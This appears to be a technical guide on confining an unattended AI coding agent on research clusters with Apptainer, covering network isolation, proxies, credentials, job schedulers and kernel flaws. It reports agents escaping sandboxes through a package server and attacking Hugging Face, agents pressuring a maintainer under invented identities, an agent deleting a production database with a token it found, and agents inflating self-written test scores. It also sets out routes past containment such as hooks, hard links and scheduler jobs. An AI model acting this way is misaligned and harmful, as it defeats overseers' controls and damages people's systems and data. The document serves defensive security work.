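Sensitive data can stay on the cluster if the researcher gives the container no outside connection and uses a local model. In Apptainer, `--net --network=none` starts the container in a new network namespace that has only its own loopback interface, so the agent can't reach the internet or the host's loopback services.

According to scitex-agent-container, this setting "kills the agent" if the agent depends on Claude. A local model avoids the problem, and the Kempner Institute directs users who want to keep everything on the cluster to separate instructions. But the researcher then gives up models offered only online and needs hardware, usually GPUs, to run the model all night. An agent that uses a cloud model needs only a small CPU allocation. The isolated agent also can't reach a model server listening on the host's network, so the simplest arrangement is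 to run the model in the agent's container.

The agent also can't download anything. If it discovers overnight that it needs a Fortran compiler, the installation fails unless the researcher has already put the package in the image or a mounted folder.

### Options that need an administrator

Many researchers would prefer the agent to reach only its model. scitex-agent-container (sac) calls a bridge network with a list of allowed destinations "the realistic answer". A bridge is a virtual switch on the host that connects the container's separate network to the outside. sac doesn't use one yet, because a plain bridge would cut its agents off from their tools and from one another. Its developers plan to have the control service listen on the bridge, but have not released this change.

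Researchers on a typical cluster also can't use the bridge network that sac's guide suggests, because the standard Apptainer installation is rootless. According to *Network virtualization* in the Apptainer 1.4 guide, only the root user can use bridge networks unless an administrator permits others to. Those permissions work only in setuid mode.

| Option | Network in the container | Who can use it |
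|---|---|---|
| No network option | The host's | Everyone |
| `--net --network=none` | Its own loopback interface only | Everyone, by default |
| `--net` with `bridge`, `ptp`, `ipvlan` or `macvlan` | A network interface of its own | Root, or in setuid mode the users and groups an administrator names |
| `--netns-path` | A network that somebody has already set up | Root, or in setuid mode named users, for paths an administrator has listed |
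| `--fakeroot` with the network called `fakeroot` | A network interface of its own | Users of a setuid installation |

Apptainer's guides don't state directly whether the `none` option works in rootless mode. The user guide says that, by default, ordinary users may choose it, while the administrator guide describes the options that begin with `--net` as "privileged". Rootless Containers says that Apptainer can't create network namespaces "with Internet connectivity", which suggests that it can create namespaces without it. A researcher should test the option on the cluster before relying on it.

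`--netns-path` is probably the most useful option for a computing centre that runs Apptainer in setuid mode. The centre could prepare one restricted network and let named users start their agents in it. But Apptainer doesn't currently support combining this option with `--fakeroot`, which the overnight agent uses to install system packages.

A bridge gives the container its own network address, but it doesn't restrict destinations. A firewall or a proxy has to enforce the list of allowed sites.

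### The advice to disable network namespaces

*User Namespaces & Fakeroot*, in Apptainer's administrator guide, recommends disabling network namespaces on the whole machine when possible. Administrators of some clusters have followed this advice, so even `none` will fail there.

Rootless mode depends on letting ordinary users create user namespaces, which attackers have often used to reach flaws in the kernel. According to Apptainer, almost all such attacks in the last few years also needed network namespaces. An administrator can therefore keep rootless containers and substantially reduce the risk by setting the permitted number of network namespaces to zero. This also reduces the need for urgent updates when someone announces a new flaw.

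Linux can't disable network namespaces for ordinary users alone, so programs that run as root lose them too. Docker and Podman then work only if users tell them to use the host's network, and administrators may have to reconfigure system services that rely on a private network. All of Apptainer's `--net` options also stop working. Its developers say these options are rarely used, which was probably a fair reason to give them up when researchers ran only programs they trusted.

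An administrator who follows the advice protects the machine from its users but also removes the researcher's only built-in way to cut off an agent's network. The two need opposite values for the same setting, though both want security. I don't think the advice is wrong, because a kernel flaw could expose everyone on the machine. But following it means any restriction on the agent's traffic has to come from outside the container, for example from a firewall on the node or around the cluster.

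Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Harvard's compute nodes have outbound access, and a university would find a general block difficult because it would also stop ordinary jobs that download data or software.

### Allowing only some destinations

Podala Narasimha describes a default-deny network for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The agent can reach only the service that looks up internet names, a gateway through which it calls its tools, and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the one that serves the model. The list identifies hosts by name because the numerical addresses of cloud services change.

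The paper also separates the agent from the sandboxes that run the code it writes. Those sandboxes typically get no outside connection. If a task needs the internet, the request requires approval and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it. The separation removes much of the conflict over the model's connection, since only the process that talks to the model needs one. Command output still goes to the model, so the provider sees it.

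sac has no such separation: a command that the model requests has the same network as the program that talks to the model. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, and it remains unclear how much the separation would slow an agent down or how many leaks it would stop.

### Filtering through a proxy

A proxy is a server that passes requests on for other programs. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes one in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in a light virtual machine. The proxy runs on the host, outside the virtual machine, and handles a web request in these steps:

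1. It decrypts the request and reads which domain it is for.
2. It checks the domain against the user's policy, which can refuse everything that isn't on a list.
3. If the service needs an access key, it adds the key from the host's password store.
4. It encrypts the request again and sends it on.

The agent can use the service without holding the key, so it has no key to reveal, but the proxy can read all of the agent's web traffic. Other connections, such as SSH, need their own rules, and some traffic can't leave at all. The proxy also becomes part of the trusted computing base, like the home-made network filter that failed at Anthropic.

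Docker's proxy works as a boundary because the virtual machine has no other route to the outside network. In an Apptainer container on the host's network, the researcher can set variables that configure programs to use a proxy, but a program that ignores them still connects directly. To block direct connections, the researcher would need a separate network or a firewall, and on a rootless cluster both usually require an administrator.

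Even with the direct route closed, the proxy checks only a request's destination, not its contents. Docker gives the example of GitHub, the code-hosting site, which most coding agents need. An agent connects to the same allowed domain whether it is reading documentation there or publishing the researcher's passwords. Docker also acknowledges that the proxy can't always prevent an allowed content delivery network from forwarding a request to a different site.

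### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this difficulty long before AI agents. It considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking access to files and other programs isn't enough if the program also has to send its owner a bill, because it can hide information in a legitimate bill.

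Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, as distinct from covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can signal another program by varying how heavily it loads the machine, and the other program can measure the load.

The overnight agent has to send requests to the model outside the container, and those requests have to include text the agent has chosen. A list of allowed destinations still helps, because it stops the agent from sending data to a stranger's server in response to a planted instruction. But data can still leave through a site on the list, and the risk is greater if that site lets anyone publish.

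Complete isolation would prevent a program from leaking data through other programs, but few useful programs can run without calling others. Lampson therefore added that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. In 2026, agents at OpenAI got out through a service that was neither trustworthy nor confined.

### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests reached the internet from containers that were supposed to have no internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The containers ran in OpenAI's own research system, not in Apptainer. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and most of the activity came from a research prototype.

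The network design was still close to what a careful computing centre might build. According to OpenAI's technical report, the containers had no direct internet access and got their software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. That server could reach the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many shared a login for the package server.

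The agents began communicating through the package server, Artifactory, which was a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms, without exploiting any flaw. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking for it, and others started doing the same. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that the permissions for installing packages were enough to create the message board the agents used in July. As they understand it, Artifactory was not designed to prevent its users from communicating.

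The agents could reach the internet only because flaws in the package server let them send requests through it. OpenAI took the server offline after an outage in early July, removed the shared login from new work, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect, and the agent got out through the package server instead.

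Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for its users, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of the company's connected clusters. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI itself. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

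Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored them. The inquiry focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI, so the account of that break-in comes from OpenAI itself.

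An ordinary coding agent is much less likely to behave this way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. Impossible tasks were also a large factor. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. But a researcher can easily set an impossible task by accident, for instance by asking an agent to repair a program whose input file no longer exists.

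OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. It also acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what this meant.

OpenAI now limits outbound traffic to approved destinations. It bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except for a controlled service that supplies stored web pages. It runs untrusted code in virtual machines and applies separate network controls to the sandbox and the cluster around it. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. These changes respond to the failure of the old design, which blocked the agents' own connections but not the package server's.

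### Open connections at other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* says AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would show their capabilities. AISI ran them in virtual machines, again not in Apptainer. The isolation held, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems.

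The agents carried out the harmful actions over the permitted connection. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages on GitHub that later agents found and used, so separate agents again communicated through an allowed website.

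This case is the closest to an agent in a `--containall` container, which isolates files well but leaves the network open. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July, when data went out through an anonymity network. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It is now adding fine-grained network controls and live monitoring to these tests, and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

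*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes incidents at Anthropic as similar to OpenAI's. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's models didn't break out of anything. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the internet connection open, while Claude had been told in its prompt that it had none.

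Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Two of the three models involved noticed signs that their targets were real but continued, one of them after reasoning that it must still be in a simulation. The third stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

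Green also mentions that Google's Gemini attacked some websites, and that in September an OpenAI agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. Both accounts are weaker evidence because he relies on news reports rather than company statements. If the September report is right, it matters for network design because even Podala Narasimha's strict list leaves DNS open.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model, and keep the access keys outside the environment. It also asks them to check this configuration before every test and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false.

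## What can an agent still do with the folders and credentials it is given?

A container limits which folders, credentials and connections an agent can reach, but it does not check whether the agent uses them as the researcher intended. If a project folder is writable, the agent can delete a year of results as easily as a temporary file, because the container treats both deletions as the same kind of operation.

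Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentS4D*, "Resource visibility alone does not authorize its use." They tested how often agents exceed what their task authorises. They built 328 test cases from 76 office tasks, and each case had one harmful instruction planted somewhere such as an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's saved memory. They ran every case on 20 combinations of agent software and model, with a fresh container for each of the 6,560 runs. In 68% of runs the agent took or attempted a forbidden action, such as leaking data or deleting files. Nearly all of those runs also produced the work the user wanted, so a user who checked only the result would probably have noticed nothing. Because every case contained a planted instruction, 68% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

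### Writable folders

If the overnight agent deletes everything in the project folder, the files are deleted from the host too, and discarding the overlay doesn't restore them. Even someone watching is unlikely to step in quickly enough. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports one alleged case with Claude Code, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports another.

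Corruption can be worse than deletion because it is harder to notice. If an agent changes how the analysis program handles missing values, the program may run without errors and give wrong results for months.

The agent can also affect the host through files that other software runs later. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists several kinds that are common in code folders: build files, editor settings, the agent's own settings, and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs when someone commits or pushes code. If the researcher commits the agent's repair in the morning, a hook that the agent wrote runs outside the container with the researcher's full rights. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes boundary bypasses in four coding agents. In almost all of them, the agent only had to write something that trusted software outside the sandbox later acted on.

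Docker advises users to treat these files like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor and review them before running anything. The usual command for listing changes, `git diff`, doesn't show hooks, so the researcher has to check the hooks folder separately.

A shared folder can also give access to a file outside it through a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. A hard link leads to the original file, unlike the symbolic link that misled sac's agent, which led to a path inside the container. Docker warns that an agent can read and change the original through the name in the shared folder, even if the file's other name is somewhere the agent can't reach.

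The most common precaution is to give the agent a fresh clone, a separate copy of the code and its history. Docker Sandboxes can do this automatically. The agent then works on a private clone inside the virtual machine, and its changes reach the researcher's repository only when the researcher fetches them, so it can't plant a hook in the original. A separate branch does not give the same protection, as Docker's *Workspace trust* points out, because the agent still has the full repository mounted.

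With Apptainer, the researcher can make the clone by hand and mount only that folder. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) similarly recommends that users of its own agent sandbox create a dedicated folder for work with agents. The sandbox won't start in the top level of a home folder.

A Git clone takes some preparation because it leaves out uncommitted edits and untracked data files. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* recommends committing everything before the run anyway, which gives the researcher a clean version to compare with the agent's changes. LLNL's sandbox can reach only the model servers by default, so the laboratory also tells users to download code and software packages beforehand. LLNL's security officers must approve access to any other web address.

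The larger burden is reading the changes in the morning before bringing them back. A researcher with forty changed files to review may be as careless as the testers in Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts. If the review is poor, the clone still protects the original from deletion, but it doesn't protect the researcher from running a harmful file they missed.

An operator can also make the project read-only and give the agent a separate folder for its output. *Using coding agents on Alps*, a guide from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), does this in its container example. This setup works well for an agent that produces plots or reports, but an agent that has to repair a program needs a writable copy of it.

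### Folders the agent can only read

A read-only mount prevents changes, but the agent can still read every file in the folder and send the contents to its model or to any server it can reach. Docker's clone mode has this limitation because the sandbox makes its private clone from a read-only mount of the original working folder, which includes files that Git ignores. The agent can therefore read files such as `.env`, which developers often keep out of the shared repository because they commonly hold passwords or access keys.

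Docker therefore recommends keeping secrets outside the project folder. But a program that expects to find its key in that folder will then stop working until someone supplies the key another way.

CSCS gives another example in which read-only access is too broad. Its script for bubblewrap, a small Linux sandboxing program, makes the host's whole file system readable and replaces the folder of SSH keys with an empty one. CSCS calls this "a reasonable default" but notes that the agent can still read files anywhere else. The script is reasonable protection against accidental deletion, but it hides only the folders it specifically excludes, so a cloud login elsewhere in the home folder remains readable. The container example in the same guide is safer for secrets because it mounts only listed folders.

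*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) controls what its agents can read more carefully than most. A model interviews a simulated business customer, builds an AI agent for that customer, and is scored on hidden tests. The score would be meaningless if the model could read the tests or learn too much about the set-up.

They give the model a read-only copy of the task description that includes only fields on an approved list. If a scan of that copy finds a forbidden marker, the run stops. They also mount the model's four log files individually instead of mounting the whole log folder, because the folder also contains a log from the simulated customer, and that file's name alone would reveal that the customer is a program. Filenames can also reveal information in research data, such as when medical scans are named after patients.

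Before any scored run, Srivastava and colleagues searched everything the model could see for signs of a leak. The search produced 348 hits, and a person had to read them to establish that none was a real leak.

An agent's settings folder is easy to overlook because the agent needs it to run. agent_sandbox, a tool that isolates coding agents on clusters without a container image, leaves these folders writable. According to its *Security Policy*, an agent in one project can therefore read records of sessions from other projects. Giving each project its own copy of the settings would prevent this, and sac's separate home folder for each agent has a similar effect.

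### Credentials

A credential lets the agent act as the researcher on another computer, where the container's limits don't apply. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database this way in April 2026. A coding agent ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send a single request that deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

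The company's founder had created the token only to manage web addresses. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder did not know that it also allowed destructive operations across Railway's whole service, and said Railway had given no warning when the token was created. The deletion took nine seconds, and the company's latest surviving backup was three months old.

A container that included the code folder and allowed a connection to Railway would not have prevented this. The agent could still have read the file, and Railway would still have received a valid request from its customer. The provider limited the damage in the end. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Backups are therefore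 a good precaution only if the agent's credentials can't delete them too.

A user can let an AI agent use a credential without revealing it. An SSH agent is a background program that holds a user's private keys and uses them on request. Docker Sandboxes connects the AI agent to this program by default. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use them through the SSH agent to log in somewhere or sign data. A proxy that adds an access key to web requests works similarly. Both arrangements prevent the AI agent from copying the key and using it after the run, but not from misusing it during the run. If the researcher signs code changes with an SSH key, a signature no longer shows that the researcher approved the change.

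On a cluster, an SSH key can let an agent bypass the isolation entirely. *Security Policy* warns that an agent with access to the researcher's SSH folder can log in to the same machine or another one and start a session outside the sandbox. It lists the protection against this as "None" and advises users not to expose the folder. If the agent needs a key, the key should work for only one service. A GitHub deploy key, for example, gives access to a single repository.

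Narrow keys take more work to manage, because the researcher needs one for each repository and has to remember what each allows. The PocketOS case also shows that a user may believe a token is narrow when it isn't. A short expiry limits how long anyone can misuse a key, but a long job may fail when the key expires. CSCS avoids that problem for the agent's model login by making the folder that holds the login writable, so the agent can renew it. This keeps the job running but loses much of the benefit of a short expiry.

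### Channels that start work outside the container

Some connections let an agent start programs that don't inherit its container's limits. The best-known example is the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker's daemon. An agent with access to the socket can request a new container with different mounts and more rights than its own.

Developers often mount the socket because their projects need Docker to build or test software. AppSci-Bench's models also need to build and run containers, but Srivastava and colleagues withhold the socket because it would give the model "root-equivalent control of the host", including every other container in the run. Instead, the model writes the instructions for building its container and sends them to a service on the host, which carries them out. The service accepts only four kinds of request: to check that it is working, submit the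 finished work, start it, and report its status. The container it starts has no host folders mounted.

The service works because the benchmark needs so few operations. A developer who uses Docker in many different ways would need a broader filter. Tilaa's *How to sandbox your AI coding agent* (2026) describes a setup that also leaves the socket unmounted, with a proxy that blocks both containers with extra rights and mounts outside an approved folder. The proxy allows more Docker commands, but the developer has to foresee every risky request. Docker's own product avoids the filtering, but it has to run a virtual machine for each sandbox, with a separate daemon inside.

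Apptainer has no daemon, and SciTeX lists the absence of a Docker socket among sac's advantages. But sac's control service can start other agents on the host, and the job scheduler on most clusters provides a similar channel.

CSCS warns that when a sandboxed agent submits a job to Slurm, CSCS's job scheduler, "the restrictions do not travel with the job". The job runs on another machine with full access to the user's account. An agent that can't see the user's home folder could therefore submit a job that deletes it. CSCS also holds users responsible for what their agents do and charges the computing time to their project.

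The simplest precaution is to run the agent on a machine where Slurm isn't available, as CSCS suggests for its container example. The agent then can't submit jobs, which is fine for a small repair but not for one that needs a large test calculation.

For agents that need to submit jobs, agent_sandbox has a broker, a program outside the sandbox that checks requests and forwards the acceptable ones. *Chaperon*, its documentation page on the broker, explains that an earlier version gave the agent access to the socket used to prove a user's identity to Slurm. Replacement commands were supposed to put each job in a sandbox, but a program could bypass them by contacting Slurm directly. The Oak Ridge launcher mounts the same kind of socket.

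The current version hides that socket and Slurm's real commands. When the agent submits a job, a substitute command sends the request to the broker. The broker checks that the job would start inside the project folder and uses only options from a list of about forty. It then wraps the job in the same sandbox as the agent and submits it with the researcher's credentials. Cancellation requests also go through the broker, and by default the agent can cancel only jobs that came from sandboxes with the same project folder. This limit would have stopped the agent in Anthropic's log that tried to cancel a job with a similar name.

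The broker makes Slurm less convenient because it blocks interactive sessions and recurring jobs, and rejects any option its developers haven't approved, including new ones. CSCS notes that the broker doesn't cover jobs submitted through FirecREST, the centre's web interface. An agent can also bypass the broker under one of the three Linux isolation methods that agent_sandbox supports, because that method can't hide the identity socket. The developers call the broker a "best-effort security mechanism" and say it has had no formal audit.

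Even a broker without gaps would check only how a job runs, not whether the project needs it. An agent could still use up the project's computing time on hundreds of pointless jobs, each properly sandboxed.

### A repository, a dataset and a push token

Suppose the researcher gives the overnight agent the analysis repository as a writable folder, the survey data as a read-only folder, and a token for pushing (uploading) its changes to a code-hosting site. Suppose also that the container works perfectly but shares the host's network. The table lists the worst outcome each grant still permits.

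| Grant | Worst permitted outcome | Precaution | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable repository | The agent deletes the code and its history, or leaves a file that harms the host when the researcher's software runs it | A fresh clone, a backup the agent can't reach, and a review before running anything | The agent ruins the clone, or the reviewer misses a harmful change |
| Read-only dataset | The agent sends every record to a stranger | Mount only the records the repair needs | The agent sends those records |
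| Push token | The agent overwrites the shared repository, and every other repository the token covers | A token for one repository that expires in the morning | The agent damages that repository before the token expires |

The grants are more dangerous together than they appear in the table. If the repository is public, the agent can publish the survey data by pushing it there, even if the network is limited to the model and the code-hosting site. The agent can also use the token to start work outside the container, since many projects run automatic jobs on the hosting service whenever new code arrives. The agent can edit the file that defines those jobs, and the jobs may have access to credentials the researcher never gave the container.

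The push token is also the easiest of the three to do without. The agent can leave its changes in the clone for the researcher to read and push in the morning, which takes a few minutes. The agent can't repair the program without the code, and it probably needs at least some of the data to test the repair.

### Whether the repair is correct

None of these precautions makes the agent's work correct. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide from a team trying out such sandboxes, tells staff that isolation doesn't replace reviewing changes before merging them, because isolation doesn't determine whether the code is correct or safe to release.

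The agent's own tests are weak evidence too. In AppSci-Bench, models could write tests for the agents they were building and use the scores to improve those agents. In 65% of the builds with a recorded score, the model scored nearly perfectly on its own tests, which often had fewer than ten examples. On the hidden tests, the best combination of model and software scored 59.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the hidden score counts the worst of three attempts on each example. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, which allow a closer comparison, the model's scores on its own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points as it revised its work, while its hidden scores rose by only 3.2.

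In all six cases that Srivastava and colleagues could score, the model also agreed to skip testing when the simulated customer suggested it.

A researcher can therefore learn more from a test that the agent didn't write and couldn't read. AppSci-Bench stops the model's container before starting the environment for the hidden tests, so no leftover process can reach them. For the overnight repair, the researcher could keep a few known-correct results in an unmounted folder and compare the program's output with them in the morning. That is harder if the program has never worked, because there may be no correct results to compare.

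## How reliable are the kernel and the container software as a boundary?

Leaving a folder unmounted keeps the agent from accessing it only if the Linux kernel and Apptainer work as designed. Every container on a host shares the host's kernel, which also enforces file permissions, memory limits and the separation between users. A single kernel flaw can let an agent bypass a correct resource declaration, and several such flaws became public in 2026.

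### One kernel for every container

If the overnight agent gains administrator rights on the host, leaving a folder out of the container no longer protects that folder. The agent could read the researcher's home folder and the files of everyone else on the machine.

A local privilege escalation is a flaw that gives an ordinary user administrator rights. "Local" means that the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. An explainer quoted in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (Schneier, 2026) includes "every containerised AI agent given shell access" among those who can.

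The explainer was about Copy Fail, a flaw that became public at the end of April 2026. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the flaw had been in the kernel since 2017 and affected most kinds of Linux. EGI (2026), a federation of research computing centres, rated it critical and noted that an attack program that was very easy to use was already public. EGI sites that had not patched their machines, applied a temporary fix or switched off the affected services by 13 May risked suspension.

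Two days after that deadline, another critical advisory from EGI (2026) described a kernel flaw that let ordinary users read confidential files, including a machine's private SSH keys and its password file.

Emergency fixes can disrupt containers too. FAU's *Temporary software problems on all clusters* (2026), a notice from a German university's computing centre, describes a restriction the centre imposed on the same day, apparently because of the same flaw. The restriction stopped debugging tools from working and broke `apptainer pull`, which downloads images. Three days later the centre began installing a corrected kernel, but warned that updating every machine would take some time.

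### What runs with administrator rights

A mistake in the privileged helper program that setuid mode uses could give a user control of the whole machine. Apptainer's developers keep this program small and say it has passed a careful review, but they also call such programs "notoriously difficult to make fully secure".

The helper also used to expose the kernel's file-system drivers, the code that interprets the format of a disk or disk image. Normally only an administrator can mount an image, so these drivers have little protection against tampered data. Setuid mode let ordinary users mount images they had written themselves. In 2022 Dykstra knew of no public attack of this kind but called it a significant risk, and Apptainer issued a security advisory about it in 2023.

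According to Apptainer (2024), setuid mode has used FUSE by default since version 1.3.0 instead of the kernel's own file-system drivers. FUSE lets an ordinary program do the work of a file-system driver. If a malformed image exploits a flaw in that program, the attacker gets the rights of an ordinary process rather than control of the kernel.

Rootless mode avoids the helper. Apptainer could make it the default in version 1.1.0 because FUSE and newer kernels let almost all its features work without administrator rights. FUSE is slower than the kernel's drivers, though Dykstra did not expect most cluster users to notice. The most complete form of `--fakeroot` still relies on small privileged programs to assign extra user IDs, but Apptainer has simpler forms that don't.

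Rootless mode has its own weakness, because a user namespace gives ordinary users access to kernel functions that previously only administrators could use. Ordinary users may then be able to exploit flaws in those functions. According to a 2026 notice from CIQ, a Linux vendor, disabling user namespaces blocks a newly found flaw and two earlier ones, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Disabling them also breaks sandboxed web browsers, and CIQ tells sites with rootless containers to plan a maintenance window.

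OSG, which coordinates research computing sites, warned in August that disabling user namespaces can stop Apptainer from working (OSG, 2026). Sites that need containers could disable network namespaces instead, which blocks the known attack on the kernel flaw, but OSG's first priority was for sites to install a corrected kernel and reboot.

Apptainer's developers acknowledge that researchers have announced more flaws in the kernel's namespace code than in Apptainer and its predecessor. They attribute the difference to the much closer scrutiny that the kernel receives, which most security experts prefer. That is a fair defence of the kernel's code, but administrators still have to update urgently after each announcement.

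Defaulting to rootless mode makes most sense on machines where user namespaces are already available. Any program on such a machine can create a user namespace, whether or not Apptainer does, so adding a setuid helper introduces a new risk and leaves the namespace risk in place. A centre that installs setuid mode reduces its exposure to namespace flaws only if it also disables user namespaces.

Starting an agent in a rootless container doesn't cut it off from this part of the kernel either. Rootless Apptainer can run inside another Apptainer container, so programs inside a container can generally create their own user namespaces. Any ordinary user could exploit Copy Fail, so choosing one mode over the other would not have prevented that.

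### Why users can bypass administrators' limits

An administrator can configure Apptainer to allow only containers from certain folders, or only images with approved signatures, for example to keep unknown software off a computing centre's machines. In rootless mode, any user who can create user namespaces can get around these limits by compiling another copy of Apptainer and configuring it freely. *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers* quotes the administrator guide, which says the limits "are not effective if unprivileged user namespaces are enabled".

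Setuid mode can enforce them, since only an administrator can install a helper with administrator rights. But if user namespaces are also available, users can run their own copy of the container software without the helper. The centre therefore has to disable user namespaces as well. It then depends on the helper being secure and can't run other software that needs user namespaces.

Ubuntu offers a middle option. According to Apptainer, version 24.04 and later let a program create user namespaces only if an administrator has installed it with a suitable security profile, so a copy that a user compiled would not qualify. This makes the limits harder to bypass, but a centre that wants people to install their own Apptainer has to turn the protection off for the whole machine.

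The lack of enforcement matters less for the overnight run than it first appears, because these limits restrict whoever starts a container. Here that is the researcher, who chooses the image and the mounts before the agent begins. The agent could compile its own Apptainer in the project folder and start an unapproved image inside the first container, but it still could not reach the home folder, because the inner container can mount only what the outer one contains. To use only signed images, the researcher can have the launch script check the signature and stop if the check fails.

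This reasoning fails if the agent can start work outside the container, for instance by submitting a job to the cluster's scheduler. An enforceable limit on containers would not help much then, since the job could run outside a container.

### Advisories for Apptainer

Three advisories show how much the effect of a flaw depends on the installation.

| Advisory | Kind of flaw | Affected mode | Response |
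|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-30549 | Ordinary users could exploit flaws in a kernel file-system driver | Setuid | Version 1.1.8 disables the mounts concerned by default |
| CVE-2025-65105 | Security restrictions requested for a container could fail to apply | Both, with an additional fault in setuid mode | Fixed in 1.4.5 |
| CVE-2026-48785 | The administrator's limit on image locations was too loose | Setuid | Fixed in 1.5.1 |

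The first was rated high severity. Apptainer (2023) explained that Linux distributors rarely hurry to fix flaws in the ext4 driver, since normally only someone who already has special rights can exploit them. Setuid mode let users without those rights exploit them too, and some older systems, including Ubuntu 20.04, had no patch for one known flaw. In response, version 1.1.8 disabled ext3 overlays in setuid mode by default, which affected anyone who kept an agent's installed packages in one. The overlays still worked in rootless mode, but they returned to setuid mode by default only with the move to FUSE in 2024.

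CVE-2025-65105 is the most relevant to an unattended agent, because it let a program inside the container disable restrictions that the person outside had asked for. These restrictions came from AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux features that limit what a program may do beyond ordinary file permissions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65105* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity and describes the affected options as little used. In setuid mode, an SELinux restriction could also fail to apply without any attack, and Apptainer only printed a warning. According to GitLab's entry, such a failure should stop the container from starting. Stopping the container would also help when a name in `--no-mount` is misspelled, which likewise produces only a warning.

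The third flaw let users run containers from folders that the administrator had not approved. SUSE, a Linux distributor, rates it as moderate and points out that people with unrestricted user namespaces can run any container anyway. The flaw affects only centres that use setuid mode and have restricted containers to approved folders. The fixed version appeared on 4 June 2026, according to Red Hat's *Bug 2484859* (2026).

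Apptainer has since reached version 1.5.3, which the vulnerability tracker Mondoo lists as an openSUSE update. The fixes noted for the later versions are to libraries that Apptainer uses. For example, Fedora's *apptainer-1.5.2-1.fc43* (2026) fixes a flaw in a Go library that could have let an attacker cause a denial of service.

A cluster may not run the newest release. Debian's *CVE-2026-48785* lists the distribution's package, version 1.4.5, as vulnerable and not yet fixed. But that version includes the fix for the failed restrictions, and the remaining flaw matters only in setuid mode, so the delay is unlikely to affect an agent in a rootless container.

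Apptainer's design can also make a flaw in another component harmless. In July 2026, Red Hat (2026) opened a report about a flaw in fuse-overlayfs, Apptainer's fallback program for overlays, that could help a process gain extra privileges. Dykstra closed the report the same day because Apptainer always sets a kernel flag that prevents programs in the container from gaining extra privileges.

### agent_sandbox's count of flaws

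agent_sandbox, the tool with the broker for cluster jobs, can use three isolation methods. Its default is bubblewrap, which builds a restricted view of the host through namespaces. The alternatives are Firejail, a similar program with a setuid helper, and Landlock, a kernel feature through which an ordinary program can restrict its own access to files. *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers* counts the publicly recorded flaws in each:

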